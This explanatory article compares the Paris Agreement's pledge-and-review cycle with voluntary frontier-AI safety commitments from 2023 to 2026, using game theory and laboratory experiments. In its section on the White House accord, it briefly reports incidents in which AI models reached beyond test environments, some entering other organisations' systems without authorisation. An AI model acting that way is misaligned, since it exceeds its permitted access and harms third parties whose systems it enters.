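# Pledge-and-review climate diplomacy as a model for voluntary AI commitments

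## What is pledge-and-review, and how does the Paris Agreement use it?

In pledge-and-review, each party chooses its own pledge instead of negotiating it with the others, reports on it publicly, submits the report to review and renews the pledge at set intervals. The best-known example is the Paris Agreement, the climate treaty that governments adopted in December 2015 under the 1992 UN climate convention (the UNFCCC). Since 2023, companies that build advanced AI systems have made safety pledges at international summits, most prominently the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies first signed in Seoul in May 2024. These pledges partly resemble the climate system, but using the climate record as a guide to them requires understanding how that system works and which parts of it are binding.

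### How pledges lost to targets and came back

Pledge-and-review is a generation older than the Paris Agreement. In June 1991, while governments in Geneva were negotiating what became the UNFCCC, Japan's delegation submitted an informal paper on the idea. The catalogue entry for UNFCCC's *Set of informal papers provided by delegations* (1991) describes it as a possible mechanism for implementing commitments under the convention. A book excerpt in *June 23, 1991* (2025), a post on the history blog All Our Yesterdays, instead describes a plan for states to sign a convention with no commitments in it, pledge whatever targets they could manage, and review them later. According to the excerpt, the proposal was a compromise between the White House, which refused targets, and the other industrialised countries, which wanted binding ones.

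The two descriptions differ on whether pledges were meant to implement commitments or replace them. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee* (1991), one delegation objected that pledge-and-review without a link to commitments would not bring developed and developing countries closer together.

*International Relations and Global Climate Change* (Sprinz, Luterbacher and colleagues) records that, in the negotiations before the 1992 climate convention, the European Community and the small island states wanted targets and timetables, while the United States and the oil producers opposed them. But the United States and other rich countries generally favoured regular meetings, detailed reporting and a procedure for non-compliance, which poorer countries feared would infringe on their sovereignty. In 2015, the Paris Agreement settled on something close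 to this combination of freely chosen targets and firm reporting. The 1992 convention went less far. Its negotiators considered pledge-and-review among other options, but the final text gave developed countries only the "aim" of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, according to C2ES (2007), a US climate policy institute.

In 1995 the parties opened talks on binding targets and dates for developed countries, with no new commitments for developing ones. The resulting Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set developed countries a collective emissions cut averaging 5.2% below 1990 levels over 2008–2012, according to IISD's history *Global Climate Change Governance*. President Clinton never sent the protocol to the Senate, and President George W. Bush announced that the United States would not ratify it, according to C2ES's *History of UN Climate Talks*. Canada ratified the protocol, missed its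 target badly and withdrew. Several other developed countries declined to take on new targets for the period up to 2020.

In *Paris*, Keohane and Oppenheimer (2016) trace Kyoto's problems to three faults in its design. Decisions needed consensus, so a handful of small states could block anything. Negotiators set precise national targets with little input from domestic politics. And the protocol exempted developing countries, including China and India, just as their emissions were taking off. That exemption was a key reason the United States refused to ratify, so Kyoto is a poor test of binding targets in general. Keohane and Oppenheimer also point to a binding treaty that worked, the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that deplete the ozone layer. But industry quickly found cheap substitutes for those chemicals, and governments could credibly threaten trade sanctions against the few states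 that might stay out. Cutting carbon costs far more, and countries that do nothing to stabilize the climate can't be excluded from the benefits.

Pledges returned at Copenhagen in 2009. President Obama and other leaders privately negotiated an accord under which each country would list its own target or planned actions in one of two appendices. Several developing countries that felt shut out blocked its adoption, so the conference only "took note" of it. IISD notes that the accord had no legal force and no mechanism to ensure that the pledges would together be sufficient. The parties nevertheless formalised its main elements a year later in Cancún. Milkoreit, in *The Paris Agreement on Climate Change*, examines how an idea that negotiators had forcefully rejected in 2009 became the basis of a treaty in 2015, and attributes the change partly to the constraints that US domestic politics placed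 on any deal.

The decisive procedural step came at Warsaw in 2013, when the parties agreed that each state would submit its own intended contribution before the Paris conference. A co-chair of those talks, writing for the research institute IIED (2021), recalls that the two chairs proposed the decision themselves, and maintains that the idea would never have become reality if they had waited for governments to ask. The word "contribution" was a compromise. IISD's *The Paradox of Pledging* reports that negotiators disagreed so much over "commitments", "plans" and "actions" that they wrote "####" in the drafts instead.

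By 15 December 2015 the secretariat had received 160 submissions covering 187 countries and 95% of global emissions. This impressive participation partly reflects how little the first step required. Countries could use any format and choose any level of effort, so they had hardly any reason to refuse, and according to Keohane and Oppenheimer, a country would have been embarrassed to turn up without a submission.

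### One turn of the cycle

Under the Paris Agreement, each country decides what goes into its climate plan, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC). The plan can be a cut in total emissions, a limit on their growth, or a set of policies. The UNFCCC secretariat records each NDC in a public registry. The parties agreed at Katowice in 2018 that countries should provide some supporting detail, such as the base year for a numerical target, and explain why they consider their NDCs fair and ambitious. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, report that governments at COP31, the November 2026 session of the yearly UN climate conference, could not agree on further guidance about the features of NDCs, so the item passes to the next session.

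The country must then submit a biennial transparency report every two years, with an inventory of its emissions and the information others need to track its progress towards its NDC. These reports follow common rules called the enhanced transparency framework. The next report from the country in this example is due by 31 December 2026.

Review has two parts. A team of technical experts first checks the report against the common rules and lists areas for improvement. The country then takes part in what the treaty calls a "facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress", a session in which other governments can question it. For the first set of reports, UNFCCC's *Draft text* (2026), which the COP31 presidency prepared, counts 140 reports submitted, 112 expert reviews and 80 parties that had completed the question session. The draft never became a decision. According to Carbon Brief's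 *COP31* (2026), the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the wider pact in the final hours for reasons unrelated to these counts.

Next comes the global stocktake, a review every five years of the world's collective progress. It does not assess individual countries. UNFCCC's *The second global stocktake* describes the current one, which opened in November 2026. Governments and others submit evidence until 28 February 2027, a technical assessment starts in June 2027, and the parties discuss the political implications before the stocktake closes in November 2028. The country in the example then takes the result into account when writing its next NDC, due in 2030. Under the treaty, that NDC is expected to go further than the last, an expectation diplomats call the ratchet.

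So if the stocktake identifies a shortfall in 2028, a country's next formal pledge is due about two years later, though Article 4 allows the country to strengthen its existing NDC at any time.

There have been three rounds of pledges: the first around the Paris conference in 2015, the second in 2020 and 2021, and the third due in 2025, for which 167 parties had filed by 18 November 2026. The first stocktake ended only in 2023, at COP28 (Jeudy-Hugo and Charles 2026, *Preparing the ground for the second global stocktake (GST)*), and the first biennial transparency reports were not due until the end of 2024. Countries therefore made their first two rounds of pledges before any stocktake was complete, and the first stocktake had no biennial transparency reports to draw on. A complete cycle in the intended order, from pledge through report, review and stocktake to a new pledge, will not have happened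 until 2030. It is therefore somewhat early to judge whether the full design works, though the separate parts already have a long record.

### What binds and what does not

UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* uses "shall" for duties and "should" or "aim" for softer provisions. The main provisions are sorted this way below.

| Articles | What a party must do | What remains its own choice |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | Prepare and maintain an NDC, file a new one every five years, and pursue domestic measures "with the aim of achieving" it | The type of target, its level, and whether the measures suffice to reach it |
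| 13 | Report emissions and progress regularly, undergo expert review, and take part in the question session | How to respond to what the reviewers find |
| 14 | Take stock every five years jointly with all other parties | What to change at home as a result |
| 15 | Accept a compliance committee that is "non-adversarial and non-punitive" | Whether to act on the committee's help |

The Paris Agreement's procedures are legally binding, but its substance mostly is not. On the usual reading, given by IISD, a country must have an NDC but is not legally required to reach the target in it. Keohane and Oppenheimer are more critical, comparing the treaty's phrase "with the aim of" to the wording on emissions in the 1992 convention that "turned out to be entirely ineffective". The International Court of Justice has since narrowed countries' freedom somewhat. Its July 2025 advisory opinion found that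 parties must exercise due diligence both in setting their NDCs and in pursuing measures capable of achieving them. The opinion is not itself binding, and it lets each government set its own target.

The ratchet is not clearly binding or voluntary. Under Article 4.3, each new NDC "will represent a progression" beyond the current one and reflect the party's "highest possible ambition". The drafters chose "will", which is weaker than "shall" and stronger than "should", and readers interpret it differently. IISD's history describes a more ambitious NDC as a requirement, whereas C2ES's history describes the treaty as merely calling on countries to strengthen their NDCs. Nobody has a mandate to tell a particular government that its new target is too low. The expert review under Article 13 covers a country's reporting and its progress towards the target it chose, and the stocktake under Article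 14 covers the world as a whole.

The Paris Agreement's targets were deliberately non-binding. This allowed President Obama to join the treaty by executive action and avoid the Senate, where the Kyoto Protocol had no chance of ratification. The political scientist Robert Falkner argues that the treaty removed one of the biggest barriers to cooperation by avoiding the dispute over how much each country should cut, and that its accountability system and ratchet could produce something more durable than loose promises. He also thinks it is far from clear that the treaty can deliver, because governments readily announce lofty aims and then avoid hard decisions.

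### Companies and net zero

Companies are not parties to the Paris Agreement and have no obligations under it, but many have adopted its goal of "net zero." This is the common name for the "balance" in Article 4.1 between human emissions of greenhouse gases and their removal, to be reached in the second half of this century. A company that makes a net-zero pledge promises to cut its emissions to a small remainder by a stated year, often 2050 or earlier, and to balance the remainder with removals, for instance by growing forests or capturing carbon dioxide from the air and storing it.

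Such pledges grew alongside the treaty, with official encouragement. The Paris conference formally recognised the efforts of businesses, cities and other bodies, and governments created a partnership to bring those efforts together. Governments soon set their own net-zero dates. China, for example, announced in September 2020 that it would aim for carbon neutrality before 2060. By 2021 the UN was collecting pledges from both companies and states. IISD counted 51 from the private sector and 31 from countries in that year's register of energy pledges.

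Review has spread beyond the treaty less successfully than pledging. IISD cites the New York Declaration on Forests, under which businesses and others made promises in speeches but had no reporting system to hold them to account, and they never met many of those promises. A company with a net-zero pledge likewise faces no treaty reviewers or stocktake, and it decides what to disclose unless a national law or voluntary scheme requires more.

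It also decides which emissions to count. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the most widely used standard for corporate carbon accounting, sorts emissions into three scopes. For a carmaker, scope 1 covers what it emits directly, such as by burning gas in its own factories. Scope 2 covers the emissions from generating the electricity and heat it buys. Scope 3 covers everything else along the chain, from the steelworks that supply it to the exhaust of the cars it sells. Since a car emits most of its carbon on the road, a carmaker that pledges net zero for scopes 1 and 2 alone leaves out most of its emissions. However, scope 3 is the hardest to measure, and it overlaps between firms. The steelmaker's scope 1 is part of the carmaker's scope 3, so adding up different companies' totals counts some emissions twice.

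### The ambition gap and the delivery gap

A country's pledge can fall short because it promised too little or because the country did not keep it. Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes a year, and its fair share of the effort to meet the temperature goal would reduce that to 50 million by 2035. It pledges to reach 70 million but emits 85 million that year. The ambition gap is the difference between its pledge and what was needed, 70 − 50 = 20 million tonnes. The delivery gap is the difference between its actual emissions and its pledge, 85 − 70 = 15 million tonnes. The total shortfall is 35 million tonnes.

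Now suppose the same country had pledged a weaker limit of 90 million tonnes and still emitted 85 million. It would have beaten its pledge by 5 million tonnes and so have no delivery gap, but its ambition gap would be 40 million tonnes and its emissions would be no lower than before. When parties set their own pledges, a record of keeping them therefore means little unless we know how demanding the pledges were, and a party that fears embarrassment can always promise less.

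Both gaps appear in climate diplomacy, though UN documents usually call the delivery gap an "implementation" gap. The COP31 UNFCCC draft expressed concern at developed countries' failings on both ambition and implementation before 2020. It also projected warming of around 2.6°C if countries carry out their plans in full. Because that projection assumes no delivery gap, it shows only the ambition gap.

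For a single country, the ambition gap is much harder to establish than the delivery gap. Anyone can work out the delivery gap from two published figures, the target and the emissions. The ambition gap requires a figure like the 50 in the example, which depends on a view of how much each country ought to cut. Keohane and Oppenheimer point out that the negotiators in Paris left that question alone in order to get an agreement.

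## What have AI companies pledged, and which parts of pledge-and-review are missing?

AI companies have made four main joint safety pledges since 2023, all voluntary: commitments to the White House in July 2023, the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and the White House accord and the Paris Call in the autumn of 2026. Only the Seoul commitments work much like an NDC, with each company choosing its own limits. The others mostly give every signatory the same list of things to do.

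### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight promises to the Biden administration, and others joined later. They promised to let people inside and outside the company attack their models in search of dangerous abilities (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and encourage outsiders to report flaws. They also promised to help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models can and can't do, prioritise research on risks to society, and build AI that helps with the world's greatest challenges.

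All eight pledges commit companies to activities and set no targets, so a delivery gap can't be measured. A company can red-team a model for an afternoon or for six months and keep its promise either way, and it doesn't have to hold the model back, however bad the findings are. The companies intended the pledges to last until regulation covered much the same issues, and they set no date for reporting on them or renewing them.

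### The Seoul commitments

The UK and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the copy in the AGORA archive of AI policy documents, lists 16 signatories. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, xAI and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. The UK government added more organisations on 7 February 2025, according to its page for the pledge, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

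The Seoul text repeats the eight promises of 2023 almost word for word, as best practices that the companies affirm. Each company also made a new promise to write down in advance how much risk is too much, and to publish this in a frontier safety framework by the next summit, in France.

Suppose a company decides that a model must never give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. It publishes that threshold, explains how it chose it and gives examples of situations that would cross it. Before releasing a model, and where appropriate before and during training, it tests how close the model comes to the threshold. If the model gets too close, the company adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or tightening security around its weights, and then assesses the remaining risk. It may go ahead only if it judges that this risk is below the threshold. If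 no safeguard can reduce the risk that far, the company has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

In substance, this last promise is stronger than anything in the Paris Agreement, which doesn't require a country that is about to miss its NDC to close any power stations. But the company sets the threshold and decides whether the model has reached it and how much the safeguards help. A country also chooses its own target, but outside experts check its figures. A company that set its thresholds very high would have a large ambition gap but would never need to break its promise.

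Some clauses limit this freedom a little. Companies should define their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments as appropriate, and it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached them. Companies also promise to be open about how they implement the commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. They should still share the withheld information with trusted actors. Finally, they promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess the risks and the company's adherence to its framework, so a company that involves no outsiders can keep this promise by saying that it doesn't.

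The Seoul text also has no ratchet. The signatories promise to keep improving their ability to assess and reduce risk, but they note that their approaches may evolve. A company may loosen its thresholds as long as it publishes the change and its reasons, whereas a country that weakened its NDC would at least contradict the wording of the Paris Agreement.

### Paris 2025 and New Delhi 2026

The frameworks were due by the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025. The summit was also the obvious occasion to ask for a second, stronger round of pledges, but companies made no new joint promise on severe risks there, and nobody set a date for revised frameworks.

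A year later, at the summit in New Delhi, leading companies offered to share anonymised, aggregated data on how people use AI, to help governments understand its effects on jobs and skills. They also offered to improve the testing of models in more languages and local contexts. Both may be useful, but neither has much to do with thresholds for severe risk. A rough climate equivalent would be a second round of NDCs in which governments planned better statistics but set no new targets.

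### The White House accord

The next pledge on severe risk, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, came from outside the summit series. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) cites press reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested the commitment at a state dinner for China's President Xi and then drafted it. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

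The accord runs to fewer than 400 words, as the AFP report in New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) points out. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four commitments, which apply to companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. These cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
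2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The clause on hacking responds to recent incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed, in which their models reached beyond a test environment. In four of Anthropic's cases, the models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation.

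This structure resembles a large company's financial controls, with internal checks, an outside auditor and a board committee overseeing both. The external auditor goes beyond the Seoul commitments, which make outside assessment optional. But the accord has no equivalent of the Seoul thresholds. The auditor assesses whether controls work, and the signatories have not agreed on any finding that would oblige a company to stop. Mascellino's account also mentions no duty to publish the auditor's findings. The reports go to the company's own board, whereas under the Paris Agreement other governments can question a country about its report.

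The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that there is no enforcement mechanism for now. The phrase "morally binding" is Trump's. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers the accord in many ways a positive step that leaves other questions open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race between developers would reduce the risks.

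The September text also had no dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December 2026 with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them from a White House statement, which names SpaceX in place of xAI, now part of SpaceX. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and to "aim" to hold a board committee meeting.

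Companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. This isn't necessarily a fault, because an auditor hired early could influence the standards. But the standards are internal to each company, so two auditors could approve quite different levels of caution. Auditors also have no deadline for finishing.

Reports differ on whether the deadlines are binding. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls them binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Semafor's original report, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), describes the accord as nonbinding, and Stan describes the pledges as voluntary. "Binding" seems too strong when there is no known penalty. The deadlines do make the accord much easier to check, because by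 February 2027 it should be clear whether six companies have each hired an auditor.

### The Paris Call

President Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call on 9 November 2026, according to the date on the French presidency's copy of the text, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). Trump was the only political leader to sign the White House accord, but several governments signed the Paris Call. Some of its promises apply only to those governments or only to developers.

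The latest official list of signatories, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), has nine countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). Stanciuc's list, in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026), has six countries and ten companies. It omits Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and includes Sakana AI. The US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

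The signatories of the Paris Call committed to establishing a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including misuse for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction and the loss of human control over a model. As part of this, they agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a public repository for shared material. Of the four main pledges, the Paris Call comes closest to the Paris Agreement's common reporting rules, but it sets no date for the format or the repository.

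In the second commitment, on responsibility, developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build in ways to shut a model down, including during training and internal use. They will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, which gives them wide latitude to refuse. They also promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised. This could be the most demanding promise in the text in countries that have such standards, but it could require nothing in countries that don't.

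The third covers information sharing, incident reporting and early warning. Much of its language is tentative. The signatories "recognize the value" of strengthening existing reporting arrangements and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Governments make a firmer promise to give whistleblowers secure and confidential channels for raising concerns without fear of retaliation.

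CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacks teeth, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared risk limits. The missing limits are the more serious problem because they would weaken the common framework even if every signatory cooperated fully. Comparable evaluations could show that one company's model gives more help with a cyberattack than another's, but without an agreed limit they couldn't show that either model was too dangerous to release. The signatories are like countries that have promised to count emissions the same way without saying how much warming would be too much.

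### The Dumfries House Principles

The most recent text is looser still. On 4 December 2026, the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises discussions on international affairs, published ten principles that grew out of a meeting of AI leaders with King Charles in September. Some are general aims, such as that AI should serve people and the environment and that its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly (Constantin, 2026, *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*). Others sound more like design requirements, such as that AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design" (Associated Press in ABC News, 2026, *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*) and that humans must always remain in control.

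It isn't clear whether anyone signed the ten principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft did, but Ditchley (2026) refers only to contributors, including participants from those companies and Amazon. It explains that the principles are meant to help people judge their choices, not to prescribe a system of regulation. A company could endorse all ten without having to give anyone a report, so they are better understood as a statement of values than as a pledge.

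### The pledges beside the Paris Agreement cycle

The table compares the four main pledges with the steps of the Paris Agreement. A dash marks an empty cell. The table omits the New Delhi offers and the Dumfries House Principles, which would have a dash in every row.

| Step in the Paris Agreement | 2023 White House commitments | Seoul commitments | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
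| Own target (the NDC) | — | Each company sets its own risk thresholds | Partly: each company sets its own internal standards | — |
| Common goal (the temperature goal) | — | — | — | — |
| Fixed renewal date (every five years) | — | Partly: one deadline in February 2025, none after it | Partly: deadlines in December 2026 and January 2027, none after them | — |
| Common report format | — | Partly: a list of topics for each framework, no template | — | Promised, with no date |
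| Outside review | Partly: outsiders test models, nobody reviews the pledge | Optional | An auditor that the company hires | Independent evaluators "where appropriate" |
| Collective stocktake | — | — | — | — |

Fourteen of the 24 cells are empty, including two whole rows. None of the pledges has a common goal like the Paris Agreement's. All of them mention safety in some form, but none states a level of risk that the companies should together stay below. None provides for a collective stocktake either. The White House accord's regular meetings are for developing standards, and the Paris Call's repository could one day supply evidence for a stocktake, but nobody has the job of assessing whether all the pledges together are enough.

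These two gaps are connected. The UN can add up NDCs and project the resulting warming because emissions are measured in tonnes, and it can compare the result with a temperature goal that governments have agreed on. One company's threshold for biological weapons can't be added to another's for cyberattacks. An AI stocktake would first need a common measure of risk, or at least a list of dangerous capabilities that every company tests for in the same way.

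The renewal row makes the pledges look stronger than they are, because its dates are one-time deadlines. After February 2025, no Seoul signatory had a deadline for submitting a new framework, and the accord's timetable currently ends on 31 January 2027. Under the Paris Agreement, by contrast, a government that files a weak NDC knows that it must file another within five years.

Outside review is the only row without a dash, but its entries are weaker than they look. An auditor under the White House accord may see far more of a company's internal workings than any climate reviewer sees of a government's, but the auditor works for the company it audits, whereas a country doesn't hire the experts who review its climate report.

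The Seoul pledge includes thresholds, the White House accord an auditor and the Paris Call a common format. Together these would cover a good part of the pledge-and-review cycle, but Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies on all three lists of signatories. Google, Meta and xAI signed in Seoul and at the White House but are not on the official list for the Paris Call. Microsoft, Cohere and Mistral AI signed in Seoul and Paris but not at the White House, and Amazon signed neither of the 2026 pledges. Zhipu.ai was the only Chinese company among the original Seoul signatories, and no Chinese company signed either pledge in 2026. In 2015, by contrast, nearly every country submitted a climate pledge, including China and the United States.

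## What do theory and experiments say public pledges can achieve?

Cutting emissions is a public good because one country pays and every country benefits. Economists study such problems with public-goods games. Suppose four countries have €10 each and can pay any part of it into a common fund. The fund doubles the money and splits it equally, so each country gets 50 cents for every euro paid in, even if it paid nothing itself. If all four pay in everything, each ends up with €20, and if none pays, each keeps its €10. But if three pay in everything and the fourth pays nothing, the fourth ends up with €25 and the others with €15 each.

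A country loses 50 cents on each euro it pays in, whatever the others do. Four countries that care only about their own totals will therefore pay in nothing and finish with €10 each, although all would prefer €20.

Letting each country announce a pledge first changes none of the payoffs. A country can still pledge €10, pay nothing and collect its share of what the others pay. Suppose a review then exposes broken pledges, and each euro of shortfall costs a country the equivalent of 60 cents in reputation. Countries now do better by keeping their pledges, because breaking one saves only 50 cents per euro. But a country can also avoid the penalty by pledging nothing. The penalty therefore closes the delivery gap but gives countries a reason to pledge less, which would widen the ambition gap. For review to raise contributions, low pledges must carry a penalty too.

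Real players differ from these four countries in ways that could help. Many people are conditional cooperators, who will contribute if they expect others to, and a believable pledge can create that expectation. Governments care about their reputations, since a country known for breaking promises may struggle to find partners in other areas. Voters may turn against a government when foreign criticism draws their attention to a broken pledge. A government that tries a modest policy may also learn what it costs and be able to pledge more next time. The laboratory games described below offer little evidence about this kind of learning, because their players know the cost of contributing from the start.

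Pessimists expect free riders to ignore public pledges and other parties to pledge only what they would have done anyway. Conditional cooperation can also reduce contributions, because people who see others holding back tend to hold back themselves.

### Weaker pledges, more members

A low pledge may be worth having if it brings in a party that would otherwise stay out. Harstad (2020) models this trade-off in *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*. In a Kyoto-style negotiation, each party's concessions depend on the others', and Harstad assumes that the outcome gives everyone's payoff equal weight. Under pledge-and-review, each party sets its own pledge and gives the other parties' payoffs a smaller weight, *w*, between 0 and 1.

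In a simplified version, a pledge of *x* units beyond what a party would do anyway lowers that party's payoff by *x*²/2 and raises every other party's by *x*. With *n* members, each pledges *w*(*n* − 1), where *w* is the weight it gives to the others' payoffs. Three members that give each other full weight (*w* = 1) pledge 2 units each, for a total of 6. If they give each other half weight, the total is 3. Pledge-and-review is therefore worse when membership is fixed, because members give each other less than full weight.

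But membership is voluntary. If a fourth party joined the three that bargain with full weight, each of the four would have to pledge 3 units. A member would get 9 units of benefit from the others at a cost of 4.5, a net gain of 4.5. By leaving, it would get 6 at no cost, because the remaining three would pledge 2 each. So the group can't grow beyond three. With half weight, the group is stable at up to five members, because smaller pledges reduce the cost of joining more than the benefit. In general, the largest stable group has 1 + 2/*w* members, rounded down.

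The table applies these formulas to six potential parties, the number of companies that signed the White House accord.

| Weight on others' payoffs (*w*) | Members | Pledge per member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 1/2 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 2/5 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 1/97 | 6 | 0.05 | 0.3 |

The last row uses the weight that Harstad assumes, for illustration, would keep 195 countries in the Paris Agreement. With only six parties, that weight would achieve almost nothing. Some looseness helps to bring everyone in, but once everyone has joined, more looseness only weakens the pledges. A small group therefore has much less reason than the UN to accept very weak pledges.

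Harstad uses the same reasoning to explain the move from Kyoto to Paris. Some countries will take part under either procedure. In an illustrative calculation, these countries do better by bargaining hard among themselves if there are 37 of them, as under Kyoto, but if there are 28 or fewer, they do better under pledge-and-review, which brings in the rest of the world. The growth of emerging economies also made pledge-and-review more attractive, because it increased the number of countries worth including.

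The model assumes that the parties are nearly identical and, for most of the analysis, that they keep their pledges. In *On International Cooperation*, Harstad (2024) also acknowledges that such games may leave out altruism and reciprocity, though he thinks these are harder to find in international policymaking than in daily life.

*A Theory of Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (Harstad, 2022) derives *w*, the weight on others' payoffs, from a veto. Each party proposes only its own contribution, but all parties must approve the whole set. A party that doesn't know how long the others are prepared to wait offers more than it would like, to reduce the risk of rejection. Under the Seoul commitments, no AI company can reject another's risk thresholds, so this pressure is absent and *w* could be close to zero.

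### What review changed in the laboratory

*An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) reports the closest laboratory imitation of the Paris Agreement. The researchers put 195 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of five. Each student had 5 cheap chips worth 10 cents and 15 expensive chips worth €1. Every chip contributed paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, each member lost €20. Above 50, the risk of this loss fell steadily to zero at 100. Counting the reduced risk, each chip beyond the fiftieth was worth about 45 cents to the student who contributed it and €2.25 to the group. Contributing an expensive chip therefore benefited the group but left its owner worse off, as in the four-country example.

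The students proposed a group target, pledged individual amounts and then contributed in two stages, seeing everyone's choices after each stage. In three of the four versions, they also graded one another on the German school scale, from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient). Depending on the version, they did this before contributing, between the two stages or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's money.

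Review mostly changed what the students promised. Groups that graded before or after contributing set significantly higher targets than groups without grades. Pledges also rose in all three review versions, though the evidence for that increase was weaker. Contributions rose by at most 19%, in the version with grading at the end, and that increase was not statistically significant (P = 0.112). In every version, average pledges fell short of the target and average contributions fell short of the pledges.

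Review may still raise contributions. Each version had only nine or ten groups, too few to detect a moderate effect reliably. If the 19% increase is real, it matters, because it reduced the average probability of the €20 loss from 84% to 62%. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that countries should keep pledge-and-review but add other measures.

Their statistical analysis also shows conditional cooperation. Review had no direct effect on contributions, but it raised targets. Higher targets raised pledges, and higher pledges led students to expect more from one another and so to give more. This cooperation broke down easily. In the six groups that contributed 50 chips or fewer, an average of 1.66 members out of five gave five chips or fewer in the first stage, compared with 0.09 in the 11 most successful groups. When the others saw this, they cut their own contributions in the second stage. Cooperation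 among six companies may likewise break down if one or two hold back.

The grades also suggest how review could discourage ambition. Before anyone had contributed, students gave better grades to those who pledged more. At the end, for a given contribution, a higher pledge earned a worse grade, because the student had fallen further short of it. The students played the real game only once, so they couldn't respond by pledging less next time, whereas governments and companies can.

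Review worked better when it had consequences. In *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory*, Lippert and Tremewan (2021) tested a simplified version of Harstad's model on 310 participants at the University of Auckland, who played 20 rounds in pairs, changing partners each round. Each player had 12 units and could put some into a shared project. In the versions with review, both players had to approve the two pledges. If either refused, the project was cancelled and both received a fallback payment.

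With no vote, players contributed an average of 2.6 units, and contributions fell over time. With a vote and a fixed fallback payment of 12, the average was 5.5 and did not fall over the 20 rounds. Payoffs were about 10% higher in all three versions with a vote than in the game without one. Harstad's theory predicted that review would work best when players were uncertain about the fallback payments, but contributions were lower when the payments were uncertain than when they were fixed. Lippert and Tremewan suggest a simpler explanation, that the vote lets conditional cooperators offer a lot without risk because they can back out if their partner offers little.

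This result depends on the power to cancel, which most AI pledges don't provide. A company that dislikes a rival's framework can complain or abandon its own, but it can't undo the rival's work. A closer equivalent would be a conditional pledge, such as "we will delay models above this threshold if the other five companies do the same". Even then, the companies would need a way to check that all six had kept to it, whereas the Auckland software carried out approved pledges automatically.

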